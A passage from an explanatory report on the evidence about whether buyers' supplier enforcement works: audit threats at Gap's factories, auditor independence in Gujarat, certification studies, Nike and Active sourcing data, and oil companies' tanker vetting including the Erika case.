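The 11.6-point gain is about 0.8 standard deviations and made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. Factories that just failed were no more likely to disappear from the data than those that just passed, so the gain did not come just from Gap dropping the worst factories.

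Gap's own auditors may have become more lenient towards factories under threat, so the researchers repeated the analysis with audits by Better Work, a programme that the ILO runs with the World Bank's International Finance Corporation. Its auditors arrive unannounced and generally don't know how Gap turns their findings into grades. The estimated effect of a failing grade was larger, at 29 points, but it comes from only 38 audits and could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 53.

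(Gap's 0.8 and Boudreau's 0.20 are not in the same units. Boudreau's figure refers to the spread of the individual measures in her index. The index as a whole varied much less between factories, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the control group at the start. Measured against that, her effect on compliance is also about 0.8.)

The evidence that a threat works is stronger than the evidence that help alone does not work. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, because Gap changed its scoring system in 2015. The interval for 2015–2016 is wide enough to include the later gain of 11.6 points, and the precise estimate of no effect comes from before the scoring change. Amengual and Distelhorst found similar results after excluding Bangladesh, and Gap's managers told them that the threat was the only major change in the consequences of a grade. The two researchers accept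 that something else may also have changed.

The comparison also understates the possible effect of help. Even factories that passed got an action plan and technical assistance, according to the Rotman School of Management, and those that failed got more. The early results therefore suggest that the *extra* help achieved little, but they don't show how the factories would have done without any help.

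Without a comparison group, a buyer could easily have mistaken improvement that would have happened anyway for an effect of its enforcement. In 2015 and early 2016, 64% of the factories that failed an audit passed the next one, although the researchers detected no effect of the failing grade. An unusually bad audit tends to be followed by a better one whatever the buyer does. After Gap introduced the threat, the share of failing factories that passed their next audit rose to 85%.

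The threat worked best on suppliers with the most to lose. Those that had sold to Gap for at least six years improved by about 26 points after a failing grade, while newer suppliers showed no clear improvement. Amengual and Distelhorst (2025), in *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, the published version, add that suppliers improved most when they faced strong competition in their product category. Gap often buys more than a third of a factory's output. This fits the compliance condition and means that a small customer, or a buyer with no alternative suppliers, should expect less improvement. Gap now uses rewards too, and says in *Assessment and Remediation* that it steers more business towards its best-performing factories.

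Even with the threat, most suppliers did not reach full compliance. Factories that failed an audit had 21.6 violations on average, and 16.3 at the next audit. The most serious violations fell fastest, from 0.8 per factory to 0.2. According to the Rotman summary, the most improved suppliers concentrated on severe violations such as unpaid benefits and overtime.

That is good for the workers, but such a system gives few points for emergency preparedness. Gap's auditors recorded low-severity faults in emergency procedures and evacuation drills in 26% of audits, and in exit routes in 43%. They rated exit problems as highest-severity violations in only 5%. A factory just below the threshold could therefore pass by correcting its payroll without practising an evacuation.

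### What enforcement costs suppliers

Better Work and Boudreau's team looked inside factories. *Responsible Sourcing?* (Alfaro-Urena, Faber and colleagues, 2022) instead uses national records from Costa Rica to examine what happened to suppliers' business when their multinational customers introduced supplier standards. It covers standards adopted since 2009. The researchers explain on VoxEU, an economics website, that the companies enforced these mostly through third-party audits and contract clauses.

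Their database covers nearly all such policies at more than 400 local subsidiaries of multinationals. They linked it to records of sales between Costa Rican firms and to records matching employees to employers. This let them see which suppliers a new policy affected and how those suppliers' sales, workforce and pay then changed. Nobody randomised the policies, so this is weaker evidence of causation than Boudreau's trial, but it covers almost a whole economy and many industries.

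Suppliers exposed to the policies lost sales and cut jobs. They paid initially low-wage workers more, and those workers became a smaller share of their staff. The codes clearly changed how suppliers behaved, since a supplier that only filed better paperwork would have had little reason to raise wages or shrink. The contrast with Bangladesh is not very surprising, because a safety committee costs much less than a pay rise.

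The effect on Costa Rica as a whole is much less certain. A longer abstract of *Responsible Sourcing?* describes an economic model used to estimate effects beyond the exposed suppliers. In the model, the codes act partly like a tax on exports, which can benefit the country if foreign buyers pay higher prices. They also distort the labour market. For instance, if exposed suppliers hire fewer people, more workers compete for other jobs and wages there can fall.

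The 2021 version of *Responsible sourcing?* concluded that the policies had increased national welfare and reduced inequality, with most of the gains going to low-wage workers. The 2022 version instead found that the roughly one third of low-wage workers who already had jobs at exposed suppliers gained significantly, but most low-wage workers lost through lower wages elsewhere and higher prices. Both versions found that exposed suppliers shrank and paid more, so these direct effects look fairly solid. The welfare estimate deserves much less confidence because it depends on the model and changed sign for most low-wage workers between versions.

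The study did not measure safety, but its main finding matters for a buyer who wants to reduce danger overall, not only in its own supply chain. When strict customers make a supplier more expensive, some production may move to firms with no such customers. If the refrigerator maker's demands moved half of the foam plant's work to an unvetted competitor next to a larger town, the total danger would grow even as the audit reports improved.

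### Who pays the auditor

All these schemes depend on somebody reporting faults honestly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) tested whether auditors report honestly when the plant they inspect is their customer. The two-year experiment took place in Gujarat, India, where private auditors report on pollution from industrial plants.

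Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as was normal. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and arranged repeat checks on a random sample of the auditors' reports. These auditors could no longer win business by being lenient, and they ran some risk of being caught if they were.

In the published version, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the normal system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. The new system made auditors more truthful. Harvard Business School's summary for managers, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, puts the fall in falsely favourable reports at 80% and says the plants themselves improved over time.

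The experiment concerned a regulator's scheme, but many buyers use the arrangement that failed there. Together for Sustainability's approved list may keep out the worst audit firms, but the firms on it still depend on suppliers to choose and pay them. A lenient auditor makes a supplier less likely to be caught, as false paperwork does, without the supplier having to falsify anything.

A buyer group could adopt most of the Gujarat reforms without a change in the law. Its members or suppliers could pay into a common fund, the group could assign auditors at random, and a second team could revisit a few sites each month. The experiment introduced these reforms together, so it is hard to say which matters most, or how much of the benefit random rechecks would achieve without central payment.

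Two differences make the result less certain for buyers. A polluting plant can't easily escape its regulator, whereas a supplier facing stricter audits can look for less demanding customers. A pollution reading is also easier to check than an emergency plan. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later, but it can't observe a past drill and would have to call a new one, preferably without warning.

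### What the trials cannot show about rare disasters

Boudreau says that her setting was not suitable for measuring effects on deaths and severe injuries. None of the factories in her trial had a death during the study. At the death rate that labour organisations recorded among the industry's 4 to 5 million workers in the year before Rana Plaza, about two of the 92,000 workers in her trial would have died in ten months. If enforcement had halved the risk, the expected difference between the two groups would have been about half a death.

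Disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza are too rare for studies of this size to detect whether enforcement prevents them. If each factory had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year and enforcement halved it, researchers would need about 47,000 factory-years of data in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that much data would take more than 1,100 years with Boudreau's 84 factories and about 70 years with the 1,366 in the Gap study.

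Researchers usually measure something more common than disasters that should be related to them, such as blocked exits or unguarded machines. This works only if the same improvements prevent both small accidents and large ones. Gloves and finger guards prevent many hand injuries, which made up most of the injuries with a known description in Boudreau's records, but they don't protect a worker in a collapsing building.

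Average improvements can also mislead if a few suppliers account for most of the risk. For example, nine well-run plants might each have a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster, and a tenth, badly run plant a 1-in-50 chance. If enforcement halves the risk at the nine and changes nothing at the tenth, 90% of the plants become much safer, but the expected number of disasters falls by only 16%. Boudreau's results on management suggest that this is a realistic worry.

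Experiments cannot measure how many global catastrophes, such as pandemics, buyers' enforcement prevents, because there is no second world to compare with ours. They could still test whether a DNA manufacturer screens its orders more carefully when a customer threatens to leave.

The trials also took place where buyers already had a reason to enforce. The Alliance formed after a disaster had killed more than a thousand people and put Western retailers under intense public pressure, and Gap's managers introduced their threat partly in response to the same disaster. The results show what suppliers did once those buyers were serious, but not how many buyers would be equally serious about a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

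## Statistical studies of codes, audits and certificates

The trials in Bangladesh and at Gap's suppliers covered a few determined buyers. Statistical studies can cover thousands of suppliers in ordinary times, but those suppliers were not randomly assigned to a code, an audit or a certificate, so researchers spend much of their effort ruling out other explanations for their findings.

### How a useless certificate can look effective

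Suppose that an industry has 1,000 plants of equal size. Half are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and half are careless and have 6. A new safety certificate changes nothing inside a plant, but 80% of the careful plants get it, compared with 20% of the careless ones. The 500 certified plants average 2.8 injuries per 100 workers, and the other 500 average 5.2. The certified plants' injury rate is 46% lower, but the certificate prevented no injuries, so the whole gap is a selection effect.

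Such a certificate can still help a buyer pick a safer supplier, but it doesn't make the industry safer, because the careless plants keep operating and sell to other buyers. It also becomes less informative as more buyers require it. Once all 1,000 plants hold the certificate, certified plants average 4 injuries per 100 workers, the same as the industry.

One way to remove the selection effect is to compare each plant with itself, before and after certification. But if a new law cuts injuries by 10% everywhere in the same year, the certified plants will improve from 2.8 to 2.52, and the certificate may get the credit. Researchers therefore subtract the change at uncertified plants over the same period. Those plants also improved by 10%, from 5.2 to 4.68, so the estimated effect of the certificate is zero, as it should be. (The subtraction has to use percentages here. In absolute terms the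 uncertified plants improved more, by 0.52 against 0.28, and certification would seem to have slowed progress.)

Another way is to match each certified plant with an uncertified one in the same industry, of similar size and with a similar injury record. Both methods fail if something unrecorded changes at the time of certification. For example, a new manager who cares about safety may apply for the certificate and also replace the old machines. Injuries then fall at that plant and not at its match, even if the certificate had no effect.

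### Certificates and injuries

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, a standard for managing product quality, with similar companies that had not. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of their injuries did not fall. Since a few severe injuries usually account for much of the cost, the adopters may have had fewer minor injuries and just as many serious ones. The adopters also grew faster and were more likely to stay in business. The standard may have caused all of these differences, but they could also have appeared because better-run companies adopted it and the matching did not fully account for that.

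ISO 9001 mainly concerns product defects, so it is a weak test of what a safety certificate can do. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, covered occupational health and safety, and required certified workplaces to identify their hazards, train staff, plan for emergencies and review their own performance. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) linked certification records to injury data for American workplaces. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate, but also that injuries fell after certification, which this difference in who sought certification did not seem to explain.

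This is the best evidence here that safety certification can make suppliers safer, rather than only identify those that were already safe. A buyer who just compared certified and uncertified workplaces would still overstate the benefit. Everyday injury rates are also a weak guide to the risk of rare disasters.

### An industry's own code

Under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, a trade association imposes codes on its members, whereas in procurement buyers impose them on suppliers. The American association adopted it in 1988, four years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its codes included process safety, pollution prevention and emergency response in neighbouring communities. In the early years, members did not have to let an outside body check their compliance.

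*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical firms. It found no evidence that membership led firms to reduce emissions faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. A firm could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to other members. Buyers who share a supplier face the same free-riding problem.

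The results for accidents are much more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, accounted for firms choosing whether to join and estimated that membership substantially reduced accidents at members' plants.

A difference in statistical method probably doesn't explain the conflict, because the same two economists also studied emissions, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and estimated that membership raised plants' toxic pollution. The results more likely differ because an accident can wreck a plant and stop production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Members seem to have followed the code where it also protected their own property. If so, such a code is more promising for a disaster that begins with an explosion at the supplier's own site than for one in which the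 supplier loses little.

### Nike's audits

Large retailers and clothing brands mostly rely on their own codes and audits rather than certificates. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analysed Nike's audits of working conditions at more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Despite Nike's substantial efforts, monitoring alone seemed to achieve little. Conditions improved considerably where Nike both monitored suppliers and helped them address the causes of bad conditions, for example by enabling them to schedule work better and raise quality and efficiency.

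This result is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Gap, whose extra help had no detectable effect until a threat accompanied it. The two companies may have offered different kinds of help. A factory that schedules its work better needs less overtime and may also earn more, so it has its own reasons to maintain the improvement. But Nike did not choose suppliers to help at random. If it invested most in factories that were already cooperative and that it expected to keep, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

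The compliance condition suggests that monitoring alone might achieve less than hoped, because auditors may miss violations or buyers may not act on the ones auditors find.

### How much the auditor matters

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed records from one of the world's largest social auditing firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Most of the factories made garments, accessories, electronics or toys. The average audit recorded about 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, pay and safety.

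The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. They also adjusted for how many times the factory had already been audited. The auditing firm told them that it assigned staff by language and availability and made sure that each team had a qualified leader, so there was no obvious tendency to send the strictest auditors to the worst factories. Any remaining difference in the number of violations that two kinds of team recorded is therefore probably due to the teams themselves.

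| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| One team member has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more (6%) |
| The team is mixed, instead of all male | nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
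| The audit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could easily be chance |

Each difference is small, but the percentages multiply in the researchers' model, so an all-male team that includes a returning auditor and bills the supplier would record about 17% fewer violations than a new, mixed-gender team that bills the buyer. Neither the buyer nor the supplier would see this effect in the audit report. Teams with longer-serving members also recorded more violations, although each additional year of service added fewer.

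These figures cover only the violations auditors recorded, and the true number is unknown. Short and colleagues treat a longer list of violations as a sign of a better audit, though it could also contain more false alarms. Their interpretation seems reasonable at least for the training result, since the courses taught auditors how to interpret labour law and spot falsified payrolls.

The 8% effect of supplier payment is small compared with that of the Gujarat reforms, which cut falsely favourable reports by 80%. The two figures measure different things, but part of the gap may be real. In Gujarat, the plants ordinarily chose their auditors. In the social audits, the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether the supplier would pay. Letting the audited firm choose its auditor may therefore distort audits more than having it pay for them.

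Recorded violations also fell with each of a factory's first few audits. The second audit found 0.9 fewer than the first, and the fourth found 2.8 fewer. Some of the decline probably comes from factories fixing problems. But suppliers also learn what auditors look for, so a buyer who sees only the totals can't tell whether a factory has become safer or just better at passing audits.

The checklist had only seven yes-or-no questions on emergency preparedness, compared with eight on toilets. Auditors recorded, for example, whether an evacuation plan existed, whether workers had received emergency training and whether anything blocked the exits. No question required them to find out how long an evacuation took.

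The answers to even simple questions like these depend on what the auditor happens to see. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, as Short and colleagues recount. Both were clear violations of the standard. A manager can unlock a door for the day of an audit, so a buyer worried about fires would learn more from one surprise visit by a competent inspector, or from a worker who had a number to call, than from a certificate.

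### Whether orders follow compliance

Even accurate audits would achieve little if buyers did not change their orders in response. Suppliers often complain that safety costs them money and brings no extra business. Distelhorst and Locke (2018), in *Does Compliance Pay?*, tested this with data from a sourcing agent, a company that finds factories for retailers and wholesalers. The agent audited factories on labour and environmental standards, graded them from A to D, and reported the grades to its customers. Only A and B counted as compliant, and 28% of the yearly grades in the main sample were A or B.

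The sample covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012. The researchers compared the change in orders at factories that became compliant with the change at factories whose status stayed the same. Becoming compliant was associated with an average increase of 4% in yearly orders (95% confidence interval: 1% to 7%), after adjusting for delivery and quality. The effect came largely from the clothing industry, which anti-sweatshop campaigners had targeted for decades.

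The agent supplied its figures in thirteen bands, one of which runs from $1m to $5m, so the 4% average comes from the factories that moved into another band and is not a typical factory's reward. As a rough calculation, a factory that sells $10m a year through the agent would gain $400,000 in orders on average. At a 10% profit margin, that is worth $40,000 a year, or up to $220,000 in the short run if half of the factory's costs are fixed. Either sum would pay for regular fire drills, but not for rebuilding an unsafe factory.

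*Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) found that one company did not reward suppliers with more orders for better labor standards. The company, which the paper calls Active, was a mid-sized North American sportswear and equipment firm with annual revenue of about $350m, around 70 suppliers at a time and a good reputation for social standards. The study linked the company's audit records, which contained 1,940 violations, to all 6,403 purchase orders it placed with these suppliers between January 2012 and June 2015.

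At one clothing factory, for example, Active's orders had little to do with audit results. By mid-2014, after two years of advice from Active's compliance staff, the factory had corrected every violation from its previous audit. It then received its smallest seasonal order of the period, worth $1.5m. In October auditors found twelve violations, including falsified records of working hours. Active placed five more orders within weeks, and its orders over three months came to $2.3m. The factory corrected all but one of the new violations, and Active then dropped it because of late deliveries and declining quality.

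The statistics show a similar pattern across the supply chain. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for seasonal changes that affected all factories. When a factory was in the worse half of the sample for violations, it received $243,000 more in orders the next season than when it was in the better half (95% confidence interval: $21,000 to $465,000). Lower prices and more punctual deliveries did not explain the difference.

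Active is unlikely to have rewarded bad conditions so heavily, since its average order per factory was only about $390,000 a season. Growth may explain both the violations and the orders, because a factory whose business with Active is growing might work longer hours and break more rules. Some of the researchers' alternative models also show no statistically significant effect. But none of them provides evidence that factories gained orders by improving, which is the finding that matters most to a supplier deciding whether to spend money on safety.

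Over 30 months, Active stopped using 13 of the 91 factories, ten from the half with the most violations and three from the other half. That looks like enforcement, but the factories with more violations may also have delivered late or made poor goods. According to Active's own records, only one in five of the factories it dropped lost its orders because of labour conditions. If that share applies to these 13, Active dropped two or three for that reason. The Alliance in Bangladesh suspended factories at a much higher rate.

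A factory also had to persistently resist correction to be among them. At one, open violations rose from 17 to 21 while Active increased its autumn orders from $468,000 to $616,000. Active didn't cut its orders sharply until the following spring, and it ended the relationship in 2014, after the manager had refused to keep records of how he disciplined workers. It then moved many of the products to a factory in Latin America that charged slightly more, so price was probably not the reason it left.

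Active's managers gave Amengual and colleagues mundane explanations for this. Several departments had to approve each order under time pressure. Factories set minimum order sizes that were hard for a mid-sized customer to meet, so most products were each made in a single factory, and moving a product to another factory could take months of samples. The compliance managers did not attend the meetings that allocated orders. Several purchasing staff assumed that any factory still on the approved list was acceptable.

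These obstacles may explain why the two studies disagree. Importers that buy through a sourcing agent can presumably move part of an order between factories more easily than Active could. The comparison also complicates the usual advice that buyers should build long, stable relationships with suppliers. Stability makes it easier to persuade a supplier and safer for the supplier to invest, but it can leave the buyer with no penalty except ending the relationship. A supplier whose compliance is poor, but not poor enough to lose the customer, then has no commercial reason to improve.

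### When one buyer's rule spreads

A purchasing rule can also affect people who never deal with the buyer. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly construction. The rules did not bind private developers. Because cities that care about the environment probably have developers who do too, they matched these cities with similar ones that had no such rule, and checked the result with other statistical methods.

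In the cities with a rule, private developers adopted LEED more often and more local building professionals became expert in it. A developer has little reason to plan a certified building if no local architect knows the standard, and an architect has little reason to learn it without customers. The city can break this deadlock by ordering certified buildings itself.

There may be a similar shortage of inspectors who can test emergency plans. If a large buyer paid for realistic tests of its suppliers' plans, more inspectors would learn to run them, and other buyers could then hire those inspectors. The comparison is limited, because the owner of a green building also gets lower energy bills and something to advertise to tenants. A chemical plant gets neither benefit from protecting the next town against a rare leak, so its other customers may not ask for the same protection even when it becomes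 cheap.

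## Ship records: oil companies' vetting of tankers

Researchers who study factories mostly have to infer the risk of disaster from injuries and audit scores. In shipping, they can count the disasters themselves, because there are tens of thousands of ships, and insurers and governments keep records of the ones that sink. Oil companies have also vetted tankers for decades, so tankers are a good test of whether a buyer's scrutiny prevents serious accidents.

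### How an oil company vets a tanker

*SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers*, by Grbić, Čulin and Perković, explains that tanker ownership moved from the oil companies to independent firms in the 1980s, and that companies increasingly hired ships for short periods. Some of the new owners were inexperienced or cut costs by lowering safety standards, and the public often blamed the cargo's owner for a spill. Oil companies therefore began to check ships before chartering (hiring) them. The charterer is the buyer in this trade, and the shipowner is the supplier.

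In 1993 the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), a voluntary association, launched the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) so that companies could share the results of tanker inspections. One member commissions an inspection and appoints an accredited inspector. Grbić and colleagues reported in 2018 that the inspector spent about ten hours on board and examined 282 items. The inspector answered each question with "yes", "no", "not seen" or "not applicable", and had to explain every "no" and "not seen". The items included drills, firefighting equipment and plans for an oil spill, so SIRE covers preparedness as well as prevention.

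The ship's operator can respond to the findings, and the report then stays available in a shared database for 12 months. OCIMF charges its full members £47 per report and other eligible companies £58, while government bodies that supervise tanker safety pay nothing.

Each charterer reads a tanker's inspection report, usually together with the ship's history and government inspection results, and decides whether to hire the ship. The inspection has no pass or fail result. Many charter contracts contain vetting clauses, so an owner whose ship gets a bad report can lose business. But a tanker that one company rejects can still carry oil for another with lower standards, which allows the same free-riding as Together for Sustainability's shared audits. OCIMF publishes no ranking of ships, and it cites competition law as its reason for staying out of disputes over who pays for an inspection.

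Other trades have similar schemes. Chemical companies use inspections by the Chemical Distribution Institute (CDI), and RightShip vets ships that carry dry bulk cargo, such as coal and iron ore.

### What SIRE 2.0 changed

Under the old system the inspector had to answer the whole questionnaire, so a crew could prepare for every question. SIRE 2.0 uses software to compile a shorter questionnaire for each inspection. The operator first sends certificates, photographs and details of the ship. The software selects every relevant "core" question, meaning one about a danger that OCIMF's members consider significant, and adds an unpredictable selection of other questions.

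The inspector compares the photographs with the ship and interviews officers and crew to see whether they can do their jobs safely. OCIMF also checks the inspectors. The tablet on which they record their answers collects data about how they carried out the inspection, presumably including how long they spent in each part of the ship, and experienced seafarers employed as quality assessors look for poor work.

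These changes address two problems that Short and colleagues found in factory audits: suppliers learned what auditors looked for, and some audit teams recorded more violations than others. But the software doesn't use a ship's past inspection results to select questions, so a tanker with a long list of old faults gets no extra questions, and charterers who want to follow up on those faults have to do so themselves. The main studies of ship losses use data from before SIRE 2.0, so they can't show whether it works better than its predecessor.

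### Whether inspected ships sink less often

*Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) provides the most direct evidence on vetting. It combines data on ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 with records from three industry vetting schemes and from American and Australian port state control (a state's inspection of foreign ships in its ports). The researchers' 2010 working paper gives the number of arrivals as 515,194.

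The researchers used duration models, which estimate how long a ship is likely to survive before an accident destroys it. These models also include ships still afloat when the study ends, counting them as having lasted at least that long. The researchers estimated how much an inspection raised a ship's chance of survival, then converted the gain into money using insured values for the ship, its cargo and its liabilities, including pollution.

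One port state inspection saved an estimated $70,000 to $190,000 on average, but the median was only about $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of ships accounted for much of the benefit. Savings were generally higher for older and larger ships. Industry vetting saved more than state inspection did, especially for tankers.

The higher estimates probably overstate the saving. Knapp (2020), in *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry*, explains that the 2011 study calculated an upper and a lower bound for the saving. The upper bound, which Knapp calls "more a hypothetical figure", assumes that each accident destroys the ship and cargo and causes the maximum insurable pollution, injuries and other damage. The lower bound adjusts for the mix of damage that accidents usually cause. For example, if an inspection cuts the chance of an accident by 0.05 percentage points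 and the maximum loss is $200m, the upper bound is $100,000. If accidents typically cost 30% of the maximum, the lower bound is $30,000.

Neither bound includes damage beyond what insurance would cover. This omission may matter little for an ordinary accident, but a very large spill can harm people and wildlife far beyond the insured amount. The "upper" bound therefore applies only to insured losses, and the total loss to society could be higher.

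The comparison between vetting and state inspection raises a more serious doubt. Port authorities often choose to inspect ships that look dangerous, which can make their inspections appear less effective than they are. Vetting can appear more effective than it is, because owners who hope to carry oil for large companies already have a reason to keep their ships in good condition. The models can adjust for recorded differences such as a ship's age, but probably not for how seriously its owner takes maintenance. The study is therefore decent evidence that inspections reduce losses, but weaker evidence that buyers' inspections reduce them more than governments' do.

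Knapp and Franses (2008) found less encouraging results in an earlier study, *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, which covered accidents of every severity. The time between inspections mostly had no statistically significant effect on the chance of an accident, and neither did detention, in which a port authority holds a ship until it is fit to leave. They attribute this to poor coordination. Because authorities and industry schemes don't trust one another's inspections, several may inspect the same ship within a short time, and the later inspections add little.

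These results are compatible if one recent inspection helps and a second soon afterwards finds little new. They also suggest that inspectors should spend more time on the riskiest ships. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) similarly concluded from more than 400,000 arrivals that port authorities could improve safety considerably by giving more weight to accident risk when choosing which ships to inspect. Knapp and Franses also recommend more cooperation in checking that owners have corrected the faults inspectors find.

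### Why large spills became rarer

Oil spills from tankers have fallen dramatically since SIRE began. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*, from an organisation that keeps a worldwide database of such spills, gives these totals for accidental spills of at least 7 tonnes:

| Period | Spills | Oil lost (tonnes) | Share of oil lost in the ten largest spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 358 | 1,134,000 | 73% |
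| 2000s | 181 | 196,000 | 75% |
| 2010s | 63 | 164,000 | 91% |
| 2020–2025 | 43 | 42,000 | 85% |

Vetting cannot explain all of this decline. More than half of the large spills since 1970 (those over 700 tonnes) happened in the 1970s, so the decline began long before SIRE. Four huge spills in 1991 and 1992, before companies began sharing reports, account for 48% of the oil lost in the 1990s. The decline has also not continued. ITOPF reported in January 2026 that there have been about seven spills a year this decade, compared with 6.3 in the 2010s. There were six in 2025, which released about 4,000 tonnes of oil.

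After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required tankers in American waters to have double hulls. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) examined whether the law had worked. American waters had 18 spills of more than a million gallons between 1973 and 1990, an average of one a year, and none between 1991 and 1995. If the old rate had continued, the chance of five years without such a spill would have been less than 1%, so the drop was probably not just luck.

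Double hulls can't explain the improvement, because the law phased out older ships gradually and had barely begun by 1995. The council's committee thought that programmes run by port authorities, classification societies and industry, including charterers' vetting, were "possibly the major reasons", but it had little hard evidence. Vetting programmes were too varied and subjective for the committee to assess their effect on the quality of the fleet. The Coast Guard's 1990 inspection data were also too incomplete to compare with later years. SIRE started only in the middle of the five years, although some oil companies had their own programmes before then.

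Double hulls probably explain more of the later decline. The committee expected a complete switch to double hulls to cut the oil spilled in collisions and groundings by two thirds. Those accidents had caused about 70% of spillage from tankers and barges, so total spillage would fall by about 47% if nothing else changed. Worldwide losses fell by 83% from the 1990s to the 2000s, even though many single-hull ships were still in use. Much of the fall therefore had other causes, such as better navigation, state inspections, vetting and luck with the few giant spills that dominate the totals.

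The effects of vetting are also hard to separate from those of the law, because the committee found that the 1990 law indirectly led charterers to rely more on ships' safety records. People in the industry told the committee that ships had improved partly because of greater awareness of liability. If so, oil companies enforced their standards partly because spills had become more expensive for the shipping trade. Vetting probably prevented some spills, but the record doesn't show how many it would have prevented without the threat of liability.

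### The *Erika*

On 12 December 1999 the *Erika*, a 25-year-old tanker chartered by the French oil company Total, got into trouble in the Bay of Biscay, broke in two and sank off Brittany. About 20,000 tons of fuel leaked into the sea, according to gCaptain's *More Than a Decade Later, Total Loses Battle Over MV Erika Oil* (2012), and damaged 400 km of coast.

Total had a vetting process, but SIRE reports at the time were poorly suited to finding this kind of danger. MarineLink's *Group Of 41 Oil Majors To Supply Tanker Status Reports* (2000) reported a few weeks after the wreck that they concerned operating standards and did not pass or fail ships on structural issues. A well-run ship can still have badly corroded steel. Charterers relied heavily on certificates from classification societies to judge the condition of the hull. The *Erika*'s society, RINA, was later convicted along with Total.

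Some charterers already had stricter requirements. The National Research Council reported in 1998 that Statoil, Norsk Hydro, Saudi Arabia's Vela and the government of Kuwait required tankers more than 20 years old to earn a high rating in a separate, stringent inspection of their condition. Of the 25 largest crude carriers, which traded almost entirely to the United States, 20 had earned the top grade. The requirement may have led owners to repair those ships, or the ships may have been good enough already. Either way, it was commercially possible to require old tankers to pass a demanding inspection before the *Erika* sank.

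After the disaster, OCIMF offered its reports to European port inspectors and announced that its own inspectors would have to pass an exam. It expected to go from 450 inspectors to about 300 as older and part-time inspectors left.

The French courts then had to decide whether a company that hires a ship can be liable for vetting it badly. In March 2010 the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed that Total "had been imprudent" in its vetting and ordered it to pay a €375,000 fine (Leblond, 2010, *French court upholds Total liability in Erika oil spill*). Participation in SIRE is voluntary, and so was Total's vetting, but the company was still at fault for doing it badly.

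However, the appeal court ruled that Total did not have to pay compensation. An international convention directs claims for oil pollution to the shipowner and protects others, including charterers, unless they cause the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that it will probably occur. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the court found that Total had been negligent in its vetting but had not been aware that pollution was probable. The court also accepted that Total had too little information to oppose the ship's departure.

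France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, disagreed in September 2012. It upheld the conviction and found that Total had been reckless, which removed the convention's protection. Total therefore became liable for the damage jointly with the other defendants (Bore, 2013). *A sea change*, an article from the marine insurer Gard, names these as RINA and the managers of two companies, one that owned the ship and one that maintained it. A headline in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2012) puts the compensation at €200m, more than 500 times the fine.

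This ruling gives charterers a strong reason to vet tankers carefully, because they can now be held liable for part of the harm to the coast. It could also tempt a charterer to avoid learning about faults, since an inspection report that lists them is good evidence that it knew the danger. But Total's lack of information did not protect it in court, and charterers seem to have responded to the threat of liability by inspecting more. Knapp and Franses (2006) describe ship inspection as an industry that oil majors largely control to limit their liability.

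Such liability is no help against a disaster so severe that no court remains to impose it. Even for an oil spill, the final ruling came almost thirteen years after the wreck.

### Paying for the same inspection twice

Shipowners complain that oil companies now inspect too much. In 2013 INTERTANKO, an association of independent tanker owners, said vetting inspections cost $300m a year (press release carried in The Maritime Executive's *Is the $300M Tanker Vetting Industry Out of Control?*). An inspection cost about $5,000 on average, and the inspector's travel could add almost as much. Many charterers insisted on their own inspection even when SIRE already held a valid report. INTERTANKO wanted each ship to have one inspection every six months that every OCIMF member would accept.

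The $300m covers all vetting inspections, including the useful ones. OCIMF has counted about 22,500 reports in 12 months on just over 8,000 vessels. Two per vessel would be about 16,000, which leaves about 6,500 extra inspections. At $5,000 each, these would cost about $33m, or roughly twice that with expensive travel. This rough check suggests that duplication accounts for a small part of the $300m, though the OCIMF count may come from a different year.

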